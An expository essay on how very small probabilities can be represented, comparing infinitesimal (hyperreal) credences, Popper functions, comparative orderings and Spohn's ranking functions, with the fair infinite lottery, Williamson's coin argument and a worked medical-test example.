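# Representing very small probabilities by ranks and orders of magnitude instead of infinitesimals

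## Very small probabilities and the ways to represent them

Probability theory represents uncertainty with real numbers from 0 to 1. A contradiction has probability 0, and a proposition that must be true has probability 1. If two propositions cannot both be true, the probability that one of them is true is the sum of their probabilities. Andrei Kolmogorov gave these rules their standard axiomatic form in 1933. Probabilities can represent a person's degrees of belief, which philosophers call credences, or objective chances, such as the chance that a radium atom decays within the hour.

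Nobody can say with much confidence whether some freak event has a probability of one in a million or one in thirty million, and in certain infinite cases no positive real number is small enough to be the probability. Some philosophers respond by adding infinitesimals, which are greater than zero but smaller than every positive real number. Other philosophers and a number of computer scientists keep less information. They record a probability's order of magnitude as a whole number called a rank, or only which of two propositions is more likely.

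### Conditional probability and the zero denominator

The conditional probability of A given B, written P(A | B), is the probability of A on the supposition that B holds. Textbooks compute it as a ratio:

P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B), provided that P(B) > 0.

For a fair die, the probability of a six given an even number is 1/6 divided by 1/2, or 1/3. Easwaran's *Conditional Probabilities* lists three uses of such conditional probabilities for people who read probabilities as states of information: updating beliefs on evidence, measuring how well evidence supports a hypothesis, and weighing the outcomes of actions. The first use matters most for ranks. Someone who learns B and nothing else replaces P(A) with P(A | B), which is called conditionalization.

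The ratio formula for conditional probability requires the condition to have positive probability because division by 0 is undefined. This requirement would do no harm if only impossible propositions had probability 0, but *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be* (Hájek 2003) collects cases in which a possible proposition has probability 0 and the conditional probability still seems obvious. If a point is picked at random from the surface of a perfect sphere, the probability that it lies on the equator is 0, since a line has no area. Given that it does lie on the equator, the probability that it lies in the western hemisphere is surely 1/2, yet the formula yields 0/0. One can try to recover the answer by taking the limit of the ratio over ever narrower strips around the equator. Strips of even width give 1/2, but strips that are wider in the west than in the east shrink to the same line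 and give a larger value, so the limit depends on a choice of strips that the question leaves open.

Hájek concludes that conditional probability should be basic and unconditional probability derived from it. Karl Popper had already written axioms that work this way, in which P(A | B) has a value even where P(B) is 0. Easwaran accepts only some of Hájek's examples. If everybody knows that a die landed odd, he sees no use for a probability "given that it landed even", because nobody updates on a possibility already ruled out. That objection does not apply to the equator example, because nobody has ruled that possibility out.

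Rounding a tiny probability down to 0 is also a drastic step, because ordinary evidence can never raise it again. If P(A) is 0 and P(B) is positive, then P(A and B) is 0, and so is P(A | B). Similarly, Spohn, whose work on ranks most later authors build on, observes in *A General Non-Probabilistic Theory of Inductive Reasoning* (2013) that a proposition with probability 1 keeps it under every standard rule of belief change.

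### The book on the desk

A reasoner must be able to consider a claim very improbable and still come to believe it when new evidence appears. *Reasoning With Qualitative Probabilities Can Be Tractable* (Goldszmidt and Pearl, 2013) gives the example of a new book lying on a desk. The probability that it is about astrology is less than one in a million, but its owner then sees a Zodiac sign on page 1 and raises the probability to about 0.999.

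The example's two probabilities, one in a million and 0.999, are probably inconsistent. They correspond to odds of roughly 1 to 1,000,000 and 999 to 1. Bayes' rule multiplies the old odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Moving from the first odds to the second takes a ratio of about a billion. Even if every astrology book opened with a Zodiac sign, no more than about one in a billion other books could do so, which is hard to believe given that those include almanacs and children's books. If anything, the slip helps Goldszmidt and Pearl's case, because the reasoning ("almost certainly not", then "almost certainly") is sensible and does not depend on the exact numbers.

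What they propose is to project probabilities onto a logarithmic scale cut into steps, and to treat beliefs that fall on different steps as differing in order of magnitude. Most everyday decisions involve fairly low payoffs, they argue, so this much precision may be enough. (Where a great deal hangs on a rare event, the argument is weaker.)

In *A Logic of Extended Probability*, Wilson (1999) explains the problems with assigning a numerical probability to an event outside all past experience. A precise value will be arbitrary, and so will the inferences and decisions that rest on it. An interval will also have arbitrary endpoints. A cautious, wide interval supports only weak conclusions, and a narrow one has the same problem as a precise value.

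### When every positive number is too large

Even when the chances are fully known, some possible outcomes have a probability smaller than every positive real number. Easwaran (2014), in *Regularity and Hyperreal Credences*, imagines a dart whose chance of landing in any region of a board is proportional to the region's area. The dart's exact centre could hit the vertical line down the middle of the board. For every n, that line lies inside a strip that covers 1/n of the board and so has probability 1/n. The line's probability is therefore below every positive real number. The same is true of a fair coin landing heads on every toss forever, because that probability is at most 1/2ⁿ for every n. Easwaran calls such propositions "minuscule", a word that leaves open whether their probability is 0 or something else.

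Hájek has a short proof that cases of this kind are unavoidable. Suppose there are uncountably many mutually exclusive propositions, such as "the dart lands exactly at r" for each real number r between 0 and 1. For any positive whole number n, at most n of them can have probability 1/n or more, or else the total would exceed 1. Every positive real number is at least 1/n for some n, so going through n = 1, 2, 3 and so on lists every proposition with a positive real probability. The list is therefore countable, and uncountably many propositions remain with no positive real probability.

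This conflicts with a principle many philosophers have found attractive, regularity, which says that only an impossible proposition gets probability 0. In the dart case, no assignment of real numbers to all the points can satisfy regularity. Philosophers dispute whether that counts against regularity or against the real numbers, and the fair infinite lottery makes the dispute more acute.

The book on the desk and the dart pose different problems. The book has an ordinary real probability that nobody knows, whereas no positive real number fits the dart, even though its set-up is known exactly. A method that solves one problem may not help with the other.

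### Four kinds of representation

The most conservative option is to keep the real numbers, assign probability 0 to the dart landing on the line, and represent the possibility of that event in some other way. Easwaran defends this option. He points out that the standard theory includes a set of possibilities and conditional probabilities as well as unconditional ones. A contradiction corresponds to the empty set and the dart landing on the line does not, so they remain distinct in the theory even though both have probability 0. This reply concerns infinite cases and does not help someone who cannot assign a numerical probability in the astrology book example.

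The second representation adds numbers. An infinitesimal is a positive number smaller than every positive real number. No real number fits that description, since half of any positive real is a smaller one, so infinitesimals need an extended number system. Abraham Robinson supplied one in the 1960s. He took all the truths about the real numbers that a certain formal language can express, and added a new symbol y with the statements "y is greater than r" for every real number r. Any finite batch of these statements can hold together among the ordinary reals, and a theorem of logic, compactness, then guarantees a number system in which all of them hold. There y is infinite and 1/y is infinitesimal. Systems of this sort are called the hyperreals, and in 1980 the philosophers Brian Skyrms and David Lewis both suggested that credences might take hyperreal values, which would rescue regularity.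 (Terminology varies a little: Wenmackers, in *Infinitesimal Probabilities*, counts 0 itself as an infinitesimal, the only one among the reals.)

Wilson uses a smaller extension of the real numbers that is easier to picture. Its numbers are fractions whose top and bottom are polynomials in a symbol ε, and one number is greater than another if it is greater for every sufficiently small positive real value of ε. In this ordering, ε is less than every positive real, ε² is far smaller than ε, and ε − ε² lies between ε² and ε, very close to ε.

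A rank keeps only the exponent of ε, so 3ε² and 500ε² both get rank 2, and ordinary probabilities such as 1/2 and 0.999 both get rank 0. Ranks measure disbelief, so a higher rank means a less likely proposition. Goldszmidt and Pearl interpret rank 1 as meaning that the proposition's negation is believed, rank 2 that it is strongly believed, and rank 3 that it is very strongly believed. They write that at rank 0 the proposition and its negation are both believable, which is not quite right. On Spohn's account, rank 0 means only that a person does not disbelieve the proposition. She may be undecided about it or firmly believe it.

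Ranks suit the astrology book well. If ε is one tenth, "astrology" starts at rank 6 and the evidence shifts the balance by about nine powers of ten, leaving "not astrology" at rank 3. Ranks are much less useful for the dart. Some possibility must always have rank 0, so treating every point on the board alike gives every point rank 0, and the ranks no longer show how improbable each single point is.

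One can also give up numbers and order propositions by the relation "at least as likely as", which is called comparative probability. Wenmackers recounts that Bruno de Finetti, studying such orderings in 1931, found that they can draw finer distinctions than real-valued probabilities can. Easwaran sketches two orderings that rank the dart hitting a line above a contradiction. In the first, p is more likely than q if it has the higher probability given that at least one of them is true. In the second, p is more likely than q if its probability is higher or if q is a proper part of p. The second ordering leaves two separate lines on the board unranked against each other.

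Orderings can also be revised. *Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability* (2025) describes systems that learn by deleting from a plausibility order the outcomes that the evidence rules out. It also proves that if belief requires a probability that stays high after new evidence consistent with the belief, no plausibility order reproduces the resulting changes in belief.

### What "without infinitesimals" means

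Authors who work with ranks often describe themselves as avoiding infinitesimals, or simply never calculate with one. They may mean three rather different things.

Spohn takes ranks as basic. He starts from plain belief, which is holding something true while remaining open to correction. Probability 1 cannot represent plain belief because it leaves no room for correction. Probability above some threshold cannot represent it either, because someone who believes A and believes B should also believe their conjunction, yet A and B can each clear the threshold while their conjunction falls short. Spohn therefore defines ranks directly as grades of disbelief, with rules for changing them, and the definition does not mention probabilities. Infinitesimals appear only later, in a theorem that matches each rank n with a probability of the order of an infinitesimal raised to the power n. This explains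 why the laws of ranks are so similar to the laws of probability.

Readers have disagreed about how important that theorem is. *Defaults and Infinitesimals* (2013) presents it as Spohn's way of interpreting and justifying ranks. Goldszmidt and Pearl (1996), in *Qualitative probabilities for default reasoning, belief revision, and causal modeling*, report that Spohn thought the connection was of formal interest only. The order of Spohn's own exposition favours the second reading. Spohn acknowledges a drawback of treating ranks as independent of probabilities, which is that he does not see how to handle statistical data with ranks, because frequencies are tied so closely to probabilities.

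Ranks can also be defined by a limit. *Fast Belief Update Using Order-of-Magnitude Probabilities*, a 2013 paper, represents the probability of each possible state as a polynomial in a small positive parameter ε. The rank of a proposition is the lowest n for which its probability divided by εⁿ does not go to 0 as ε goes to 0. For example, a probability of ε² − 5ε⁴ has rank 2, because dividing it by ε gives a quantity that goes to 0, while dividing it by ε² gives one that goes to 1. Every value of ε is an ordinary real number. But the ranks describe a whole family of distributions as ε approaches 0, and they may not accurately describe any single distribution in it.

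The remaining sense keeps ε fixed, say at 0.1, and rounds actual probabilities to the nearest suitable power of ε. One in a million becomes rank 6, or rank 3 if ε is 0.01. A person with real data would want this version, but the laws of ranks hold only approximately in it, since enough small probabilities can add up to one with a lower rank. In *On Transformations between Probability and Spohnian Disbelief Functions* (2013), Giang and Shenoy look for ways to translate between ordinary probabilities and Spohn's ranks, partly to meet the concerns of practitioners. Spohn's *A Survey of Ranking Theory* singles out their method for avoiding infinitesimals.

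In practice, writers mix these senses, sometimes within a paragraph. In their 1996 paper, Goldszmidt and Pearl begin with an engineer who writes each probability in some base b and keeps only its leading digit. They then drop the digit and keep its position, remark that this is equivalent to treating the base as an infinitesimal, and end by taking a limit as ε goes to 0. After that, the calculations use whole numbers. Many papers likewise use infinitesimals to justify the rules for ranks and then calculate without them. Wenmackers notes that mathematicians often use the hyperreals in the same way, to prove results about the real numbers more easily.

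Wilson shows when a conclusion reached with infinitesimals still holds without them. He reads ε as the small, unknown probability of some reference event, so that "A has probability ε" means that A is exactly as likely as that event. Suppose that P(A | B) is at most ε³, that P(B | C) is at most ε, that A implies both B and C, and that the probability of not-C is at most nine times that of A. Then P(A | C) is at most ε⁴ / (1 − 9ε³), barely more than ε⁴. The bound still holds when ε is 0.1, where it is about 0.000101. Wilson proves that any conclusion drawn from finitely many premises in his logic also holds for every real ε below some positive threshold. The threshold depends on the premises, so an ε of 0.1 may be small enough for one argument but too large for another.

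## The fair infinite lottery: infinitesimal probabilities and the objections to them

A fair infinite lottery has one ticket for every whole number 1, 2, 3 and so on, and each ticket has the same chance of winning. That chance can't be a positive real number, because enough tickets would then have a combined probability above 1. If each had probability one in a billion, for example, a billion and one tickets would be enough. A probability of 0 conflicts with countable additivity, a rule that extends the ordinary addition of probabilities to endless lists of mutually exclusive propositions. If every ticket has probability 0, this rule makes the probability that some ticket wins 0 + 0 + 0 + ..., which is 0, although some ticket is certain to win.

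De Finetti kept the zero probabilities and gave up countable additivity. *Fair Infinite Lotteries, Qualitative Probability, and Regularity* (DiBella 2022) lists the problems this causes, including "nonconglomerability", which means that a proposition can be very probable given each possible answer to some question and yet not very probable overall. Suppose two such lotteries take place. Whatever number wins the first, only finitely many numbers are no higher, so the second winner is almost certain to be higher. By the same reasoning, whatever number wins the second, the first winner is almost certain to be higher. These conclusions cannot both be right. Many philosophers have concluded that a fair lottery over the whole numbers makes no sense.

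A third option is to give every ticket the same infinitesimal probability, which is positive but so small that the total for any finite number of tickets is less than every positive real number. Rudolf Carnap was looking for probabilities of this kind by 1960, before Robinson had built the hyperreals, but his draft came out only in 1980, the year of Skyrms's and Lewis's proposals. Both proposals relied on a 1969 construction by Allen Bernstein and Frank Wattenberg, who had used hyperreals to give every point of a line segment a positive probability. Infinitesimals preserve regularity, but they don't remove the two-lottery puzzle. Given the number that won the first lottery, the probability that the second winner is higher is still within an infinitesimal of 1.

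### Four arguments for regularity

Lewis wanted a rational person to be able to conditionalize on any possible proposition. If someone learns that the winning ticket is one of the first ten, and that proposition has probability 0, the ratio formula divides by 0 and gives her no new credences. Easwaran accepts that she must be able to learn it, but he rejects the ratio formula as the definition of conditional probability. Popper's axioms don't rely on it, and Kolmogorov supplied an alternative in a later chapter of the book that contains the formula. The argument therefore shows that people need conditional probabilities in such cases, but leaves open whether the condition has a positive probability.

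Lewis also argued that a person who gives a possible proposition probability 0 is stubborn, since no evidence will ever bring her to believe it. That is true of evidence with positive probability, but evidence that itself had probability 0 can raise her probability. For example, if she learns that the winner is among the first ten tickets, her probability for ticket 7 can rise from 0 to 1/10. A defender of regularity could answer that nobody ever gets evidence of this kind, but Easwaran replies that in that case there is no evidence that she is stubbornly ignoring.

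He then argues that the same objection applies to infinitesimal credences. Suppose ticket 7 has an infinitesimal probability and the evidence has a positive real probability, however small. The new probability of ticket 7 is at most the old one divided by that real number, which is still infinitesimal. So a person with infinitesimal credences also needs evidence of infinitesimal probability before she can believe that ticket 7 won. She can avoid this only by giving up conditionalization or changing a basic law of probability, and either would also make Lewis's argument fail.

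Skyrms added an argument from betting. If a person's credence that ticket 7 will win is 0, she should think it fair to give away a bet that pays a dollar if it wins. This is a bad deal, because she might lose a dollar and cannot gain anything. Easwaran answers that a credence only has to settle what she does at prices above or below it. When the price equals her credence, her expected gain is 0, so she may refuse the deal because she can lose and cannot gain. The standard betting argument for the laws of probability survives this change. The bettor in that argument is sure to lose some definite amount, so every price can be made slightly attractive to her and she will still lose.

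The remaining argument for regularity is about what 0 means, and Easwaran suspects that it is the one that really persuades people. Zero is the lowest possible credence, so it ought to stand for certainty that something is false. A person who gives 0 both to ticket 7 winning and to a contradiction therefore seems equally sure that both are false, but she is not. Easwaran attributes this argument to the "numerical fallacy", the assumption that the number P(A) has to express everything about a person's attitude to A. Her attitudes to the two propositions already differ, because she leaves open the possibility that ticket 7 wins but not that the contradiction is true. Together, his replies remove the reasons for demanding regularity, but they do not make regular credences irrational, and he does not claim that they do.

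### Distinctions that credences lack

His other objection is that hyperreals have too much structure. Other parts of the theory can add a distinction that the numbers leave out, but they can't remove one that the numbers include and the person doesn't make.

Easwaran supports this with an argument about physical agents. Suppose that a person's credences depend on physical facts that real numbers can fully describe. Suppose also that the function from those facts to the credences is simple enough for ordinary set theory to prove that it exists without the axiom of choice. (That axiom lets mathematicians assume that infinitely many choices have been made without giving a rule for making them.) Given some assumptions about very large infinite sets, set theory without the axiom can't prove that there is any function from real inputs to nonstandard hyperreal outputs. It follows that no physical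 person has an infinitesimal credence in an ordinary proposition, such as one about darts or coins.

Bottazzi and Katz (2021), in *Infinite Lotteries, Spinners, Applicability of Hyperreals*, answer the related complaint that the choice of a hyperreal system is arbitrary by pointing out that one can work in a particular system that Vladimir Kanovei and Saharon Shelah defined in 2004. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that nobody can single out a system of hyperreals. It is less effective against Easwaran, who knew of the definition and noted that it needs the axiom of choice. A better reply to him would challenge his assumption that one must be able to establish the link between brains and credences without that axiom. He defends the assumption by analogy with the thesis that a computer could simulate any mental process, which is plausible but hardly settled. Easwaran does not object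 to people who use hyperreals as a convenient model without taking every feature of it literally.

### A coin tossed forever

An argument that the philosopher Timothy Williamson published in 2007 needs no set theory. Someone tosses a fair coin once a second, forever. Let H1 be the event that every toss lands heads, and H2 the event that every toss from the second onwards lands heads. H1 happens just when the first toss lands heads and H2 happens. The tosses are independent, so

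P(H1) = 1/2 × P(H2).

But H2 is also an endless run of heads with the same coin, and differs from H1 only in starting a second later. Williamson concludes that they have the same probability. P(H1) would then be half of itself, which is true only of 0. The same algebra holds for hyperreals, so P(H1) couldn't be a nonzero infinitesimal either.

The argument depends on the premise that two events of exactly the same physical kind have the same probability. Parker (2018), in *Symmetry arguments against regular probability*, derives this premise from the claims that the laws of physics are the same at all times and places and that the laws together with the local circumstances fix the chance of an event. Since credences should follow known chances, the premise also applies to credences.

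Colin Howson objected in 2017 that the two events are not alike. In the mathematical model, an event is a set of possible sequences of tosses. H1 contains one sequence, heads forever, while H2 contains two, because the first toss may have landed tails. Parker replies that Williamson was comparing physical coin tosses. Each toss in H1 can be paired with the toss that follows it, and the two runs then match in every physical respect. The first toss is as irrelevant to H2 as lunch is to a raffle, even though one could split a raffle win into winning on a day with tuna for lunch and winning on a day without.

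Vieri Benci, Leon Horsten and Wenmackers made a different objection in 2018. H1 has the same probability in a model that starts counting at the first toss as H2 has in a model that starts at the second. They say Williamson wrongly inferred from this that H1 and H2 have the same probability within a single model. Parker replies that Williamson made no such inference, but argued for the equality from the physical likeness of the runs. If that reason is good, any accurate model must make the probabilities equal. Parker seems right about both objections, because they show only how to build a consistent model in which H2 is twice as probable as H1, and nobody had denied that this can be done.

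Parker also describes a case that does not need infinite time. Take a point on a circle, then the point one radian further round, and so on without end. No two of these points coincide, because no whole number of radians makes a whole number of turns. Turning the set by one radian moves each point onto the next, so the result is the same set without its first point. Now pick a point of the circle at random, with no direction favoured. The set must have the same probability before and after the turn, so the missing point has probability 0. This argument assumes that a perfectly symmetrical random choice is possible. Parker admits that no known physical principle guarantees this, and that his attempt at a realistic example, with quantum fluctuations, is debatable. But people who take the infinite lottery seriously have little reason to dismiss a symmetrical spinner as unrealistic.

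Ord (2025), in *Evaluating the Infinite*, sketches a theory that starts from the chance that an event has still not happened by time t and replaces t with an infinite number, ω. For a coin tossed at a rate λ from time t₀, the probability of heads forever is about 2 to the power −λ(ω − t₀). Starting one toss later doubles this probability, a result that Williamson rejects and Ord lists among the theory's attractive properties. However, it makes the chance depend on an absolute date. If two identical coins are each tossed once a second, and one starts a day after the other, the later coin is 2 to the power 86,400 times as likely to land heads forever, a difference that Parker's principle rules out.

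H1 includes one possibility fewer than H2, so if every possibility has nonzero probability, H2 must be more probable, however physically alike the two are. Someone who wants regularity therefore has to give up Parker's principle. Thomas Hofweber defends infinitesimal chances by denying that local circumstances and laws fix the chance of an event. Easwaran instead drops the assumption that any two events are comparable. Suppose a second coin starts its endless run one second after the first, so that its tosses coincide with those in H2. It seems wrong to call the second coin's run of heads more probable, or less probable, than either H1 or H2. An ordering can leave that run unranked against both and still put H2 above H1. Hyperreal probabilities can't do this, because any two hyperreals are comparable.

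It is also unclear which infinitesimal P(H1) could be. Easwaran imagines that the tosses continue past all the finite seconds, so that some are numbered by infinite hyperreal integers. Heads on every toss up to some infinite N has probability 1/2ᴺ and guarantees H1, so P(H1) is at least that large. But for any infinitesimal, some infinite N makes 1/2ᴺ larger. P(H1) would therefore have to exceed every infinitesimal while staying below every positive real, and no such number exists. The problem arises because H1 concerns only the finite tosses. The hyperreals have no last finite number and no first infinite one, so a calculation that follows their rules cannot stop exactly where the finite tosses end. Ord chooses to stop at ω, but in his discussion of infinite sums he lists this as an open problem, because stopping at ω/2 would also include every finite term.

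### Which infinitesimal?

Ord explains how to build the hyperreals from infinite sequences of real numbers. Two sequences stand for the same number if they agree at a "large" set of positions. Any set that misses only finitely many positions is large, the overlap of two large sets is large, and exactly one of any set and its complement is large. A full choice of large sets that satisfies these rules is a free ultrafilter, and there are many such choices.

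The probability of a group of tickets is the number represented by the sequence of its shares of the first ticket, the first two tickets, the first three, and so on. For ticket 7 the sequence is six zeros followed by 1/7, 1/8, 1/9, and so on, which agrees with 1, 1/2, 1/3, ... at all but six positions. The sequence for every other ticket also agrees with it from some point on, so each ticket has probability 1/ω, where ω is the number represented by 1, 2, 3, .... The even-numbered tickets give 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2, and so on. Their probability is 1/2 if the even positions form a large set, and 1/2 − 1/(2ω) if the odd positions do.

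Kremer (2014), in *Indeterminacy of fair infinite lotteries*, points out that for some sets of tickets the indeterminacy is far more than infinitesimal. Tickets whose numbers have an even number of digits, for example, make up about 91 per cent of the first 99 tickets, 9 per cent of the first 999 and 91 per cent of the first 9,999, and the share keeps swinging between these values. Depending on the ultrafilter, their probability can be close to 1/11 or close to 10/11, and nothing about the lottery machine favours one answer.

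Alexander Pruss objects more generally that there is no rational reason to give a single ticket one infinitesimal probability rather than another. (Earlier, in *Infinitesimals are too small for countably infinite fair lotteries*, Pruss (2014) had argued that all of them are much too small.) A short calculation shows why this objection is hard to answer. Every hyperreal probability is a real number plus an infinitesimal part, which may be 0 or negative. If we double all the infinitesimal parts, the probability of ticket 7 goes from 1/ω to 2/ω, and that of "some ticket other than 7" goes from 1 − 1/ω to 1 − 2/ω. The probabilities of exclusive propositions still add up, certainty still has probability 1, and the order of the probabilities does not change. We therefore cannot tell from a person's judgements about which of two things is likelier whether she gives ticket 7 a probability of 1/ω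 or 2/ω.

In *Internality, transfer, and infinitesimal modeling of infinite processes*, Bottazzi and Katz reply that Pruss relies on "external" functions. The transfer principle, which carries truths about the reals over to the hyperreals, does not apply to such functions. Their own models are "internal". They choose an infinite whole number N and treat the lottery as if it had N tickets. By transfer, N equal probabilities must add up to 1, so each ticket gets 1/N. The doubled function gives each ticket 2/N, for a total of 2, so it breaks the transferred rule for sums. Pruss had speculated that smaller number systems, without a transfer principle, might escape his objection. Bottazzi and Katz find probabilities in the familiar systems of this kind less expressive than real-valued probabilities, though this matters little for finite problems of the kind that Wilson's extended numbers serve.

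Their reply works once N is chosen, but the choice of N is arbitrary, since N + 1 would have served as well. A lottery with N tickets in this sense also includes tickets with infinite numbers, which the original machine did not contain. Ord acknowledges the same gap in his own theory, where he has no principled reason for measuring the infinite in units of ω. He suggests that one might choose a unit by fiat, much as any platinum rod could have served as the metre. An arbitrary choice is reasonable for a unit of measurement, but less satisfying for a number that has to be somebody's actual degree of belief.

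### Keeping the real numbers

Popper's approach to conditional probability handles the lottery using only real numbers. It takes P(A | B) as basic for every pair of propositions and requires that P(A | B) × P(B) = P(A and B). When P(B) is positive, this is equivalent to the ratio formula. When P(B) is 0, both sides are 0, so the equation does not constrain P(A | B). Ticket 7 can then have probability 0 of winning, but probability 1/10 given that one of the first ten tickets won. Functions that obey Popper's axioms, called Popper functions, also distinguish impossible propositions from possible ones with probability 0. Every proposition has probability 1 given a contradiction, including the contradiction itself, but a contradiction can have probability 0 given that ticket 7 won.

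In 1994 the philosopher Vann McGee showed how close this is to the proposal of Skyrms and Lewis. Replacing each conditional probability in a hyperreal probability function with the nearest real number gives a Popper function, and every Popper function arises in this way. McGee concluded that the two approaches "come to the same thing". But many hyperreal functions lead to the same Popper function. For example, the original lottery and the one with doubled infinitesimals do, since in both ticket 7 has probability 1/10 given that the winner is among the first ten. According to Easwaran, the extra detail in the hyperreal version does not correspond to anything in the person.

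Joseph Halpern has found a case where an infinitesimal difference in credence would affect an agent's choices. Suppose that her credence in p is 1/2 + ε, with ε infinitesimal, and her credence in not-p is 1/2 − ε. If she can have either 100 dollars if p or 100 dollars if not-p, she bets on p. If the prize for not-p is a cent larger, she bets on not-p. No Popper function describes her, because its values are real numbers and both credences round to 1/2. Whether this counts in favour of hyperreals depends on whether anybody has such preferences. A person who always breaks ties towards p would behave in the same way, and we could explain her choices without attributing an infinitesimal credence to her.

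Lexicographic probabilities also use only real values, but in an ordered list of functions, where later functions matter only when the earlier ones are not enough. John Kemeny described a version in 1955. For an ordinary coin, the first function might give heads and tails 1/2 each, and the second might give probability 1 to landing on its edge. Someone who learns that the coin showed neither heads nor tails switches from the first function to the second. The position of the first function that gives a proposition a positive value is something like a rank, because the position of "A or B" is the lower of the positions of A and B.

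Easwaran notes that his argument about physical agents does not count against Popper functions or lexicographic probabilities, since one can define both constructively. But lexicographic probabilities cannot give a regular treatment of the fair infinite lottery. Regularity here would require every ticket to get a positive value from some function in the sequence. In a fair lottery, a function that gives one ticket a positive value must give every ticket the same value, and no real-valued probability function can do that for infinitely many tickets. This fits with Halpern's general result that, without countable additivity, some Popper functions match no lexicographic sequence.

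### Comparing tickets without numbers

DiBella shows that part of the problem remains even if we replace numerical probabilities with comparisons of likelihood. The argument uses a rule called monotone continuity, the counterpart of countable additivity for comparisons. The rule applies to any infinite sequence of propositions in which each implies the next. If B is at least as likely as every proposition in the sequence, then B must be at least as likely as the proposition that at least one of them is true.

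Let B be "a ticket numbered 2 or higher wins", and let the members of the series be "ticket 1 wins", "ticket 1 or 2 wins", "ticket 1, 2 or 3 wins" and so on. B is at least as likely as each member, because all tickets are equally likely and B covers infinitely many of them, while each member covers only finitely many. By monotone continuity, B is at least as likely as "some ticket wins", which is the same as "ticket 1 wins or B". The addition rule for comparisons lets us remove B from both sides, so a contradiction is at least as likely as ticket 1 winning. This violates what DiBella calls weak regularity, the principle that no impossible proposition is at least as likely as a possible one.

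A version of the proof works for a uniform random choice from an interval, such as an idealised dart throw. This is awkward for anyone who rejects the infinite lottery because it violates countable additivity, since the usual real-valued treatment of the dart is countably additive and has seemed unproblematic. DiBella concludes that such a person should reject the dart as well. Someone who is willing to give up monotone continuity can keep both. DiBella constructs an ordering for the dart that compares lengths first, uses single points to break ties, and satisfies all the other rules.

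One could instead abandon weak regularity, so DiBella defends it. Suppose a person ought to be as confident in a contradiction as in ticket 1 winning. By the addition rule, she ought to be as confident that ticket 1 loses as she is in a certainty. But then she ought to be certain that ticket 1 loses, so its winning was never an open possibility for her. A critic might reply that one can be as confident in "ticket 1 loses" as in a certainty without being certain of it, since both have probability 1. DiBella answers that this commits the numerical fallacy, because it infers equal confidence from equal probabilities.

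Williamson's coin argument also works with comparisons in place of numbers, and it then counts against weak regularity. DiBella doubts the premise about physically similar events, because it assumes that an event has its chance independently of other events. Chance may instead be fundamentally a relation between events, in which case H2's chance could depend partly on how H2 compares with H1. DiBella does not claim to have established this view of chance. Still, the clash between giving every possibility some weight and treating similar events alike does not come from infinitesimals, since it arises without any numbers.

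### Where infinitesimals remain in use

These objections concern infinitesimals as the literal values of someone's credences or of physical chances. Mathematicians mostly use infinitesimals for other purposes. Wenmackers explains that the construction of the measures Peter Loeb introduced in 1975 uses infinitesimal probabilities, but the finished measures have only real values. The choice of infinitesimal during the construction therefore makes no difference to the result.

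Ord wants to keep the hyperreal values, mainly for comparing infinite amounts of good. His example is the St Petersburg gamble, which pays 2 units of value with probability 1/2, 4 units with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8 and so on. Each prize adds 1 to the expected value, so the total is infinite. By the usual rules for infinity, a half chance of playing is then worth as much as playing. Ord assigns the gamble the value log₂ ω, rounded down to a whole number, and a half chance of playing is worth half of that value.

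Game theorists have a more everyday reason to care about events of probability 0. A player has to plan a reply even to moves she is sure her opponent will not make, which requires probabilities conditional on those moves. Halpern's 2010 comparison of hyperreal, lexicographic and Popper probabilities appeared in *Games and Economic Behavior*, a game theory journal. A game with finitely many moves involves no infinite lottery and no endless run of tosses to shift by one second. The player mostly needs to know which unlikely moves are far less likely than others, and whole numbers can represent that.

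## Ranking functions: degrees of disbelief as whole numbers

Spohn developed ranks in the 1980s to repair a theory of belief that took its standard form in a 1985 paper by Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson. The theory describes a person by the set of propositions she believes and an ordering of how reluctant she is to give each one up. When she learns something that contradicts her beliefs, she drops the least entrenched ones first. Huber explains in *Ranking Theory* that the theory does not provide a new ordering of the beliefs that remain, so she has no guidance when her beliefs are contradicted a second time.

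Spohn's remedy was to replace the ordering with numbers and give a rule for changing them. He set it out in a 1983 thesis and a 1988 paper, and developed it at length in a 2012 book. He first called the functions that assign these numbers "ordinal conditional functions", and he credits Goldszmidt and Pearl with the name "ranking functions".

### The laws and a medical test

A ranking function κ assigns each proposition a whole number or infinity, which measures how firmly a person disbelieves it. A proposition that must be true has rank 0, and a contradiction has rank ∞. A disjunction has the lower of the ranks of its parts:

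κ(A or B) = min{κ(A), κ(B)}.

If there are finitely many possible worlds (complete ways things might be), the rank of a proposition is therefore the rank of the least disbelieved world in which it is true. At least one world has rank 0, since otherwise the person would disbelieve every way things could be. Spohn defines the rank of B on the supposition of A as a difference:

κ(B | A) = κ(A and B) − κ(A).

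It follows that κ(A and B) = κ(A) + κ(B | A), so disbelief adds up along a conjunction.

Suppose that a doctor gives rank 3 to the proposition that her patient has a certain disease. There is a test for it. If he is healthy, a positive result has rank 2, and if he has the disease, a negative result has rank 1. Correct results have rank 0. Adding the ranks gives the four combinations:

| | Positive result | Negative result |
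|---|---|---|
| Disease | 3 | 4 |
| No disease | 2 | 0 |

A positive result has rank 2, the lower number in its column. When the doctor sees one, she subtracts 2 from both numbers in the column, which leaves "disease" at 1 and "no disease" at 0. She still disbelieves that he has the disease, but only to degree 1. She then orders a second test, whose errors are independent of the first's, and it is also positive. Two false positives have rank 2 + 2 = 4, while the disease with two correct results still has rank 3. Subtracting 3 from each leaves "disease" at 0 and "no disease" at 1. The doctor now believes, to degree 1, that he has the disease.

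Spohn also uses a single number, the two-sided rank, which is the rank of a proposition's negation minus the rank of the proposition. The doctor's two-sided rank for the disease starts at −3. Each positive result adds 2, the rank of a false positive, and each negative result subtracts 1, the rank of a false negative. Two positive results raise it from −3 to −1 to +1, and a third would raise it to +3. Bayes' rule for odds has the same form, except that it multiplies by likelihood ratios instead of adding ranks.

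The economist G. L. S. Shackle had proposed the minimum law in 1949, as part of a theory of "potential surprise". He considered defining conditional degrees as differences, but preferred to give a conjunction the higher of two degrees instead of their sum. Spohn, in *Isaac Levi's Potentially Surprising Epistemological Picture*, writes that his own account depends entirely on the definition of conditional ranks. In the medical test, Shackle's rule gives any number of false positives degree 2, the same as one. The disease, at degree 3, would therefore remain the less credible explanation however many tests came back positive.

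### Belief and suspended judgement

A person disbelieves A if κ(A) is above 0, and believes A if she disbelieves its negation. If A and its negation both have rank 0, she suspends judgement. They cannot both have positive ranks, because their disjunction must be true and so has rank 0. If the doctor had started with the disease at rank 2, one positive result would have left her undecided.

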